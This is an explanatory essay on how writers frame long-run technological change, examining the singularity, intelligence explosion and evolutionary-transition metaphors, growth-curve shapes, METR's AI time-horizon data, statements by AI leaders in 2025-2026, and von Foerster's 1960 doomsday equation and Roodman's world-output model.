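# Singularity, evolutionary transition and other ways of describing long-run technological change

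## What does a metaphor do when it describes technological change?

Long-run technological change is the change over centuries in what people can make and do, through developments such as farming, writing, printing, steam power, electricity and computing. Writers rarely have a vocabulary for change on that scale, so they borrow one. The best-known borrowed term is "singularity", which in mathematics means a point where an equation stops giving a finite answer. Other writers speak of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines able to design better machines set off ever faster improvement, or of an "evolutionary transition", a biologist's term for events such as single cells joining into many-celled bodies. Others compare a new technology with the industrial revolution, electrification or the printing press.

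All of these descriptions of technological change start out as metaphors. Choosing one is a framing, because it makes some facts and options stand out and leaves others in the background. For example, calling the change an explosion leads people to ask who is close enough to be hurt, while comparing it to electrification leads them to ask how long the infrastructure will take to build.

The choice of metaphor matters now because of artificial intelligence (AI), which most of these writers have in mind. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish, without help, software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The research group METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) measures this ability by the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes in half of its attempts. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon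 of 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-examination of METR's data. METR's 2025 report found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Different metaphors imply that this pace will hold, speed up or slow down. Such forecasts already shape policy and individual choices about education and careers, as Ge, Bastani and Bastani point out in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026).

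### Metaphor, analogy and model

A metaphor describes one thing, which researchers call the target, in terms of another, called the source. Flusberg and Matlock (2026), in *Metaphor*, use the example "love is a journey", where love is the target and the journey is the source. The travellers correspond to the partners, bumps in the road to their problems, and the destination to their shared goals. Many other features of a journey, such as the need for luggage, don't apply to the couple.

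A metaphor becomes an argument from analogy when someone uses the likeness to infer a further fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the form of such an argument: the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that living creatures inhabit them. His observations were sound, but he lacked a reason to believe that moons and orbits have much to do with life. Someone who argues that AI will do to wages what the steam engine did, because it is useful in as many trades, likewise needs a reason to believe that the range of trades has much to do with the effect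 on wages.

Unlike a metaphor, a mathematical model consists of equations that yield numbers, which measurements can contradict. The philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones, as cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that we judge an analogy by how closely its source and target resemble each other, and a model by how well it makes sense of the data. Equations also apply far more widely than pictures do. The encyclopedia's *Models in Science* gives the example of a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit, which are physically different but obey the same equation. So if population growth follows an equation that is also used in physics, the fit alone gives no reason to apply the rest of the physics to population.

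Writers on technological change switch between metaphor, analogy and model, often within a page. They have used "singularity" as a vivid name, as a premise in arguments about what anyone can foresee, and as a property of an equation that researchers fitted to historical data. A reader who misses the switch may treat evidence for the equation as evidence for the metaphor.

### What gets through the filter

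In *More about metaphor* (1977), the philosopher Max Black restated an influential account, first published in 1955, of how a metaphor picks out some features of its target. For Black, the source of a metaphor is the whole system of beliefs that comes with a word. Whoever makes the metaphor projects those beliefs onto the target, and in doing so selects, emphasises and suppresses features of it. One of his examples was "Marriage is a zero-sum game". Such a game is a contest between two opponents in which one can win only at the other's expense. Applied to marriage, these beliefs describe a sustained struggle in which one partner gains power, money or satisfaction only if the other loses it. They leave out anything the couple gain together. A point-by-point comparison would have listed the differences as well as the likenesses. Black compared a metaphor to blue spectacles, through which the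 wearer just sees a blue scene.

Black thought that a metaphor carries over the beliefs common among its speakers, whether or not they are true. If a writer calls AI a new industrial revolution, readers will apply to it whatever they believe about the old one, perhaps child labour and smoke, or a long rise in incomes. Black also thought that no rule fixes which implications a hearer should draw, so two people can share a metaphor and disagree about most of what follows from it. Psychologists now run experiments on how far such choices of wording change opinion.

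Black described the filter but gave no procedure for checking what it lets through. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who wrote on models in the 1960s, gave one that sorts the features of a comparison into three groups. In the old picture of a gas as a crowd of tiny billiard balls, the *positive analogy* consists of the features that match, such as having mass, and the *negative analogy* consists of those that don't, such as having a colour. The *neutral analogy* consists of the features not yet known to match or differ, such as whether balls and molecules have the same cross section when they collide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the neutral features are the useful ones in research, because researchers can test them. Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked well for hydrogen, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that its neutral features turned out to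 be negative when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron.

Comparisons between technologies can be sorted in the same way. AI and electricity are alike in that both have uses across many trades. They differ in that AI systems can help design better AI systems. The question worth debating is whether the economic gains from AI will take as many decades to arrive as those from electricity did, which is still unknown.

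Sometimes, though, scientists have no literal description to check the metaphor against. Richard Boyd, in *Metaphor and theory change* (1979), argued that even fairly mature sciences use metaphors to develop their theories. He called these metaphors theory-constitutive. Psychologists, for example, began to speak of thinking as "information processing" before they could specify how a mind resembles a computer. They used the phrase to guide their research and left the details to later work.

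Such a metaphor can fail, and *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (Cummiskey, 1992) examines what happens when it does. Physicists once explained heat by "caloric", a subtle fluid that bodies were supposed to hold as a sponge holds water. Caloric theory did well in experiments on heat transfer and supported much work on melting, boiling and thermal expansion. Physicists then found that heat and work convert into each other, which would be impossible if heat were a fluid that could not be created or destroyed, so caloric had never existed. Cummiskey distinguishes a theory that accounts for the observations from one that also uncovers the nature of the thing itself, and caloric theory did only the first. An analogy may also survive when it deserves to fail, because researchers who believe in it keep constructing data that conform to it.

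Much of the writing on singularities and evolutionary transitions is at the early stage Boyd describes, because nobody has a literal theory of a society that contains machines more capable than people. It would be unfair to dismiss a metaphor for that reason, but we need more than a few matching data points to trust it.

### Three curves that start out alike

Claims about technological change often depend on the shape of a curve. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, called a singularity in mathematics. In an S-curve, the percentage rate starts high, then falls as growth levels off at a limit.

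Imagine three quantities that all start at 100 and all grow, to begin with, by about 4% a year.

| Year | S-curve (limit 1,000) | Exponential | Hyperbolic (infinite in year 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 122 | 122 | 123 |
| 10 | 148 | 149 | 152 |
| 20 | 213 | 223 | 244 |
| 40 | 397 | 495 | 772 |
| 60 | 615 | 1,102 | 3,906 |
| 80 | 795 | 2,453 | 62,500 |
| 100 | 904 | 5,460 | infinite |

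After ten years the three quantities differ by about 3%, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide. After forty, the hyperbolic quantity is nearly twice as large as the one on the S-curve. The exponential quantity doubles every 17 years, while the first three doublings of the hyperbolic one take about 16, 13 and 11 years.

The early likeness follows from the equations. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, begin with the commonest S-curve, the logistic, in which a quantity y grows at the speed

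k × (1 − y/L) × y

where k is the initial growth rate and L is the limit. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost exactly 1, and what remains is k × y, which is exponential growth. The brake is in the equation from the beginning, but early data carry almost no information about it. Hyperbolic growth escapes notice for a similar reason. In the table its rate has crept up from 4% to only 4.4% a year by year 10. By year 90 it is 40%.

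More data from the early part of a growth curve may not help at all in estimating its limit. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half their limit and only then begin to slow. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from the first half would not be enough to work out the limit. The spread of a new technology could behave like this, since the earliest users are enthusiasts, and it may be impossible to infer anything about the reluctant majority from their habits.

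Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to place the turning point, where growth begins to slow, too close to the present. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. For decades, others predicted that world production was about to peak, but it kept increasing, as Sandberg and colleagues noted in 2021. Estimates of the limit also tend to be too low. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows, so it recommends the fit with the highest ceiling.

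METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves on its AI time-horizon data and found that the exponential fitted best. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the results for 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025, and found that the turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. That date is somewhat suspect, because S-curve fits tend to place the turning point close to the end of the data. METR also fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which counts every doubling equally, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so the newest models, which have by far the longest horizons, dominate their result.

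Ge and colleagues grant that data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or an S-curve. Their better argument, about mechanism, is that language models first improved through more data and larger size, then levelled off, and that training them to reason step by step started a second S-curve that multiplied the gains of the first. If so, the exponential is a series of S-curves, and it lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. They dated the turning point of the second curve to June 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reproduced METR's plot in October 2026, and the plot still showed an exponential increase, though an S-curve that had only just passed its turning point would look much the same.

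Knowing the mechanism helps with forecasting in general. In 500 simulations, Sandberg and colleagues estimated the limit of an S-curve from five noisy early points. The true limit was 1. Their average estimate was 0.88 when they did not know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did, although any single trial could miss by much more.

### Five questions for any framing

A curve is therefore a weak basis for a forecast unless someone can explain what produces it, and a framing has to cover more than the curve. These five questions apply to each framing, whatever field it comes from.

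1. What shape does the change have? A singularity in the strict sense requires hyperbolic growth. Forecasters commonly model the spread of a technology into use as an S-curve. An evolutionary transition may have no characteristic curve, only a before and an after.

2. What unit is changing? It could be a single machine, a company, the world economy or the human species. Growth curves are mostly silent on this, while for the evolutionary framing it is nearly the whole subject, since there the claim is that units which once reproduced separately become parts of a new one.

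3. Who or what drives it? An explosion runs by itself once somebody has lit the fuse. An industrial revolution has inventors, investors, workers and parliaments in it, and any of them might have acted otherwise.

4. What can anyone know in advance? Some writers on the singularity hold that we cannot foresee events beyond the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Anyone who compares AI with electricity is assuming that the past remains a usable guide.

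5. What comes afterwards? An S-curve ends in a plateau and an evolutionary transition in a new kind of individual. Economic historians who divide the past into foraging, farming and industry would expect another long period with its own typical growth rate. A hyperbolic curve gives no answer, because the formula stops at the date when it reaches infinity and the world presumably does not.

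## What have writers meant by "the singularity"?

The word "singularity" entered writing about technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on game theory, quantum theory and early electronic computers. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam gave the subject only one sentence, without explaining the word or recording which of the two men had used it, and he didn't mention intelligent machines in the passage.

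Ulam was a mathematician too, and both men would have known "essential singularity" as the technical term for a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. A page later, Ulam described von Neumann's way of forecasting from his knowledge of history as "a sort of analytic continuation". Mathematicians use analytic continuation to extend a function beyond the region where they first defined it, and a singularity is a point to which they cannot extend it. If Ulam meant the two terms to fit together, the singularity in history is the point where even someone with von Neumann's knowledge of the past can no longer project it forward. This reading is a guess about a single sentence, but it is closer to how later writers used the word than the image of a curve rising to infinity is.

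Von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) argued that the accelerating industrial revolution had reached an absolute limit on safety, though not on progress. Technology had always had more territory to spread into, but that territory was running out. The idea of acceleration is older. The American historian Henry Adams proposed a "law of acceleration" in 1904, and Eden's *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) lists him among the writers who tried to explain accelerating change with a single law of nature.

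Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, connected the word to machines. In the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he predicted that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then go through a change we could no more see into than "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*). He complained that writers who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

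Ten years later, Vinge (1993) gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He described the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded", caused by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Vinge (2010) stood by those dates in a talk, *The Technological Singularity*.

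Vinge knew that he had changed the meaning. He thought von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would only get more technical riches than they could absorb.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the word to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In a passage that Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes, he called it "a future period" in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Although he describes a period rather than a point in time, Kurzweil also names a year, 2045. According to *Technological singularity*, an archived overview of the subject, he chose that year because he expects machine intelligence by then to far exceed all human brainpower combined. He kept the date in *The Singularity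 Is Nearer* (2024), along with his forecast of human-level AI by 2029.

### A missing value, a centre and a horizon

The mathematical picture can be illustrated with a quantity equal to 1/(10 − t), where t is the number of years from now. The quantity is 1 after nine years and 12 after nine years and eleven months. After ten years it has no value, because the formula divides by zero, and after eleven years it is −1.

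Applying this picture to technology requires a measurable quantity that grows in this way, and the formula for its growth then gives a date. But the formula fails at that date, since beyond it the formula gives impossible values, such as a negative number of computers. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares this with gravity. Both Newton's and Einstein's equations contain singularities, which show where each theory stops applying, and physicists still use the equations everywhere else. Sandberg regrets that many people dismiss the technological singularity as unphysical because they assume it must involve a real infinity, which most of its proponents never claimed.

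The other two pictures come from black holes. A black hole forms when a giant star collapses so far that even light cannot escape from it. According to the theory, density and the curvature of space-time become infinite at the centre, which physicists call a singularity. As an image of technological change, the centre implies that our concepts will fail. Eden thinks it suits superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level, because familiar measures lose their meaning there. An IQ test designed for people would be of little use for measuring such a mind.

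The event horizon is the boundary around the black hole, and nothing becomes infinite there. Light from inside it never gets out, so outsiders cannot see in, and anyone who crosses it cannot return. A traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing it. Applied to technology, the horizon implies that people cannot foresee what comes after it, and that they might pass a point of no return without noticing. The image implies nothing about how fast technology grows.

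The black hole analogy is also imperfect because an observer can stay outside a black hole forever, whereas people who live through a technological change find out what comes next. Mary Hesse, writing about scientific models, called such differences the negative analogy.

Writers often confuse the singularity at the centre of a black hole with the horizon around it. Vinge came close to this confusion in 1983 when he called the centre impenetrable, since it is the horizon that stops outsiders from seeing in. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* describes him as comparing the arrival of superintelligence to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", but the singularity is at the centre. The confusion matters because the two images support different claims. Someone can believe we are about to cross a line of no return without believing that anything is growing explosively,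 and evidence of explosive growth does little to show that we cannot turn back.

Eden traces the modern use of the word "singularity" to black holes rather than to mathematics. This is right for Vinge but implausible for Ulam, who wrote as a mathematician about a decade before physicists adopted the name "black hole".

In *The Singularity*, the writer Stewart Brand (1999) distinguished the centre of a black hole from its horizon and considered what else the metaphor implies. Gravity near a black hole stretches a falling traveller into a long thin strand, and Brand compared this to a society pulled apart by the pace of change, with some people over the horizon and others far behind. He also thought that a good metaphor hides distractions, such as whether the singularity is supposed to be good for you. That may be a distraction for a futurist, but it is the main question for anyone deciding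 whether to build the machines.

### Three schools that contradict one another

By 2007 people were using "singularity" for so many things that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expected an intelligence explosion, complained of "Singularity paste". Yudkowsky (2007) divided the discussion into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
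|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps getting faster | Progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so we can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than new gadgets would | To know what such a mind will do, you must be as smart as it is, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
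| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, until minds far beyond ours exist | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, so someone could easily believe all of them: that technology is speeding up, that it will soon produce minds better than ours, and that those minds will improve themselves and make the world very strange.

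The strong claims, however, contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster extends today's trend in computer chips to the year 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky notes that this contradicts the event horizon, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superior mind. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because progress should depart from the old trend once machines do the research at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. The event horizon and the intelligence explosion conflict too, because predicting a rapid climb to superintelligence means predicting what happens beyond the horizon, which is impossible on the strong version of the event horizon view.

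No consistent theory can combine, as stated, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, Vinge's claim that we can't predict what comes after it, and Good's claim that machines will design ever better machines. Someone who wants all three has to weaken at least two, and what is left is usually close to the core claims.

Yudkowsky also wanted a definition to have implications. Some enthusiasts had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. He refused to count this as a school because he saw no implications in it.

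The later forum post *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* tries to judge the schools against events. It rates accelerating change and the event horizon highest. It rates the intelligence explosion lower, largely on the expectation that the energy needed for computing would slow any AI takeover to a pace of years. A commenter replied that physical limits leave enormous room for improvement over present computers, and asked whether an explosion that took a week instead of a day would still count as one. The question is fair because Yudkowsky's strong claim includes a mechanism and a rough speed but no threshold below which it would count as false.

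### Nine meanings and one definition

Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the study of S-curves discussed above, collected nine meanings from the literature. Yudkowsky's three are among them, and Sandberg agrees that they are the main groups. The other six are:

- technology that speeds up the development of better technology
- the arrival of superintelligence, by whatever route
- a shift to a new form of organisation, such as a global superorganism
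- a crisis that growing complexity brings on
- the midpoint of an S-curve, where acceleration gives way to slowing
- progress that becomes infinite at a finite date

Infinite progress is the only one of the nine meanings that strictly matches the mathematical term, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who think it plausible. Another, the midpoint of an S-curve, is nearly the opposite of an explosion. D. J. LePoire, one of the analysts Sandberg cites, fitted S-curves to the history of physics and found a midpoint in 1925, which would be the singularity of physics in this sense.

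The equations show how little can separate these meanings. In one simple model, knowledge X grows at the speed

g × X^φ

where g sets the pace and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential and X is finite at every date. If φ is even slightly above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. Let X start at 1 and grow at first by 4% a year. It then reaches infinity after 25 years if φ is 2, after 250 years if φ is 1.1, and after 2,500 years if φ is 1.01. The bare fact that a model contains a singularity therefore tells us very little about the coming decades.

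Kurzweil made the word "singularity" famous, but his own model contains no singularity in the mathematical sense. He assumes that knowledge grows faster as computing resources grow, and that those resources increase exponentially. This gives a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate rises exponentially but which stays finite at every date. Sandberg objects that computing resources should also depend on knowledge, and that any such feedback would make growth infinite at a finite date. When Kurzweil discussed the point with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he found infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out anything faster than his double exponential.

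In 2016 the computer scientist Eden concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of the century share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. In an earlier overview in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), Eden, Steinhart and colleagues had left superintelligence out of the definition because they took it as implied.

The definition is useful because people can dispute its parts one at a time. Eden cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity. He thinks the next step is no more important than the earlier appearances of complex systems in cosmic history.

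The definition doesn't match how people use the word. Ulam's sentence refers to acceleration and a break but not to superintelligence. Sandberg describes a "linear" singularity, in which machine intelligence rises from far below the human level at a constant speed instead of accelerating. In this scenario, people hardly notice differences between feeble machines, so they are surprised when machines pass through the narrow human range and keep going.

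Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, distinguishes two senses of "acceleration". Exponential growth accelerates if we count the amount added each year, but not if we count the percentage. At a steady 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most writers who expect an explosion therefore have hyperbolic growth in mind, which is a far stronger assumption.

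Eden also warns that the word covers two very different prospects. In one, separate artificial minds overtake us and may threaten our existence. In the other, people merge with their technology and become superintelligent themselves, free of disease and ageing. Vinge included both, and a listener who hears only "the singularity" can't tell which one the speaker fears or hopes for.

Sandberg also warns in his survey that historical data on the pace of change are relevant to the singularity only if it results from a process already under way. Such data probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because those depend on what happens once new kinds of mind exist.

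### What AI leaders meant in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted "near the singularity; unclear which side." The remark makes sense if the singularity is like an event horizon, which a traveller can cross without feeling anything, but not if it means infinite growth, which nobody could overlook.

Altman used that image in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that we are past the event horizon and that the takeoff, the phase of rapid gains in AI, has begun. He also described progress as one smooth exponential curve that looks vertical to anyone facing forward and flat to anyone facing back. But every exponential curve looks this way from every point on it, so no point stands out as a singularity.

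The gentle singularity keeps one part of the black-hole picture, a line that we cross without noticing and cannot recross. It drops the infinity and nearly all of the ignorance about what lies beyond the line. Altman suggested what AI might achieve in each of the next two years, a kind of forecast that is normal among believers in accelerating change but that a strict follower of Vinge would rule out. Accelerating change is therefore the label on Yudkowsky's chart that fits the essay best, despite its talk of horizons.

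A year later Altman went further, saying on a podcast in July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained this as the claim that AI can now improve itself. Altman again thought he could predict what would follow, and expected the result to be "hugely positive" for the world. He still spoke of "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point.

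The claim that AI helps to build better AI is true but weak, because engineers have long used computers to design computers. Vinge pointed to such tools in 1993. The stronger claim, that AI now improves itself without human involvement, was still premature in August 2026, when Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

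Elon Musk had also been saying since January 2026 that we are in the singularity, but for a different reason. He said AI "is already superhuman at many things". This is closest to Sandberg's sense of the singularity as the arrival of superintelligence, but "many things" is too weak a standard. In 2010 Vinge required creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, spoke of "standing in the foothills of the singularity". This replaces the black hole with a mountain and reverses what the image implies, because a climber in the foothills can see the summit, knows roughly how far away it is and can walk back down. The new image doesn't fit any of the three schools' strong claims, though it is compatible with all three core claims.

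Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the word "singularity" and prefers "the AI exponential". His term belongs with accelerating change, and it is the closest of the four descriptions to the data, since METR found that an exponential fitted its time horizons better than a hyperbolic curve. Yet Axios reported in the same article that Anthropic expects its model Claude to be able to automate nearly all AI research and engineering soon, which is the premise of an intelligence explosion. If automation made progress much faster, the percentage growth rate would rise and "exponential" would no longer describe the curve.

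Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, went further and gave a date, announcing that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January 2026. Kurzweil reserves the word for the time when machines outthink all of humanity combined, which he expects in 2045. The year 2026 is within the range Vinge forecast, but his definition requires that machines surpass us in everything and that we can no longer foresee what they will do. The second condition does not seem to have been met, since the executives who announced the singularity in 2026 went on making forecasts.

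## Does the record of economic growth point to a singularity?

The strictest meaning of "singularity" is infinite growth at a finite date. It is also the easiest to check, because it can be tested against quantities that people have measured. Researchers have tried world population and world output, which is the value of all goods and services produced in a year. Both have grown far faster in the past few centuries than before. One famous formula for population reaches infinity in November 2026, and a more recent one for output does so around 2047.

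### How a formula reaches infinity

In hyperbolic growth, a quantity Y grows at the speed

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+b)

where dY/dt is the amount added per year, a sets the pace and b is a number above 0. This is the earlier equation for the growth of knowledge, with 1 + b in place of φ. The percentage growth rate is a × Y^b.

To get a formula for Y itself, move the Ys to one side and add up all the changes since the start, when Y had the value Y₀:

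1/Y₀^b − 1/Y^b = a × b × t

The larger Y becomes, the closer 1/Y^b gets to zero. It reaches zero, which would make Y infinite, at the time

t = 1 / (a × b × Y₀^b)

This is an ordinary finite number for any b above 0.

If b = 1, a = 0.02 per year and Y starts at 1, the solution is Y = 1/(1 − 0.02t), which initially grows at 2% a year. Y reaches 2 after 25 years, 4 after 37.5 and 8 after 43.75, and it becomes infinite after 50. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. An exponential curve that starts at the same value and grows at a constant 2% a year would reach only about 2.7 in that time.

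Most of the growth comes at the end. In the example, Y is still only 10 when the singularity is five years away, and 100 when it is six months away. No physical quantity can follow such a curve all the way, so the important questions are when and why a real quantity stops following it.

### Friday 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) applied this kind of growth to the human population in *Doomsday*. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. The paper starts from the standard picture in population biology, in which fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so crowding slows population growth and produces an S-curve. But people can talk to one another and so form coalitions. *Doomsday* suggests that humanity might therefore behave like a single player in a game against nature,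 and play better as its numbers grow.

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the formula

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a b of almost exactly 1, so this is nearly the worked example above. The formula typically missed their data by about 7%.

The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the 13th was chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster's paper also said, in a deadpan tone, that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

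The table compares the formula with actual population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 (January) | 205 | 8.3 |

The last actual figure is the UN's, cited in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

The equation did well for a surprisingly long time. In 1994, halfway between the paper and its predicted doomsday, population was still above the equation's prediction, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. But the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The growth rate the equation requires is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until doomsday, or 1.7% in 1968, 2.1% in 1980 and 3% in 1994.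 By 1980 at the latest, real growth was slower than this, but population stayed above the curve for another decade or more because it was already ahead, so the totals alone still seemed to support the equation.

(Readers who look up the doubling times will find a discrepancy. The paper's equations imply that each doubling takes half of the remaining time, or 33 years in 1960, but it prints a factor of 0.445 instead of 0.50. The doubling time of about 30 years in Shendruk (2026), *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, appears to come from that factor.)

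Growth left the curve because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, as Shendruk points out. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for this choice. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that this would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family.

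It is hard to tell how seriously they meant the rest. The historian MacEachern (2026) searched von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* and found that he had trained as a magician and always kept up the performance in public. Rocha (2026) discussed the paper with von Foerster and reports, in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to project a fixed model forward, and to urge people to act before the planet's limits forced change on them.

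A woman from Wolfville, Nova Scotia, may have made the best forecast in the story. In a letter that MacEachern found in the archive, she told von Foerster in November 1960 that overpopulation would soon take care of itself if women could have only the children they wanted. She had identified a cause of slower population growth that data on total population could not have revealed.

### Why would more people mean faster growth?

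Von Foerster's idea of a coalition was suggestive but lacked a worked-out mechanism. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

Kremer's model has two parts. The first is that more people produce more ideas. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas. A better plough has to be invented only once, however many farmers then use it, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population. The second part comes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that population rises until food runs short. On this view, better technology before the industrial era led to more children rather than higher incomes, and population kept pace with technology. Together the two parts make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the b = 1 case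 again.

Kremer then looked for evidence that didn't depend on the shape of a single curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland. If the model is right, technology should have advanced faster in the regions that started with more people while they were apart. By about 1500, when ocean voyages began to reconnect them, the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming and cities. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, Tasmanians did so with a simpler set of tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

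Kremer's model predicts this order. This is stronger evidence for a cause than another close-fitting curve, because the prediction could easily have been wrong. Still, there are only five regions, and the larger ones also had more kinds of plants and animals that people could domesticate. That could produce the same order even if the number of inventors made no difference.

Output can also grow hyperbolically, though with a different exponent. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) covers population and output from the year 1 to 1973. In the model, the surplus each person produces above subsistence is proportional to population. The total surplus, which is the surplus per person times the number of people, is therefore proportional to the square of population. If population follows a hyperbola with b = 1, the total surplus follows one with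 b = 0.5.

### World output and the year 2047

David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated b directly from world output and got about 0.55. His data start in 10,000 BCE with output of $1.6 billion a year, which is 4 million people times $400 each, a standard estimate of subsistence income. They end in 2019 with output of $74 trillion, twice as much as in 2000.

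A smooth curve through these data does not account for plagues, wars or luck. Roodman therefore built a model in which random shocks raise or lower output and each shock affects all later growth. Financial economists use similar mathematics to price stock options. Roodman hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable.

When Roodman ran his model forward from 2019, it gave a probability of 1 in 10^69 that output would never explode. The median date of the explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) still gives 2047 as the median.

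The range is too narrow because it covers random shocks and imprecise estimates of the model's parameters, but not the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. Von Foerster's formula had a margin of only 5.5 years, and its equation failed. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* fitted another model and put the singularity at 2052, give or take 10 years, for both population and the economy. It interpreted the singularity as a change to a new kind of behaviour, not as literal infinity.

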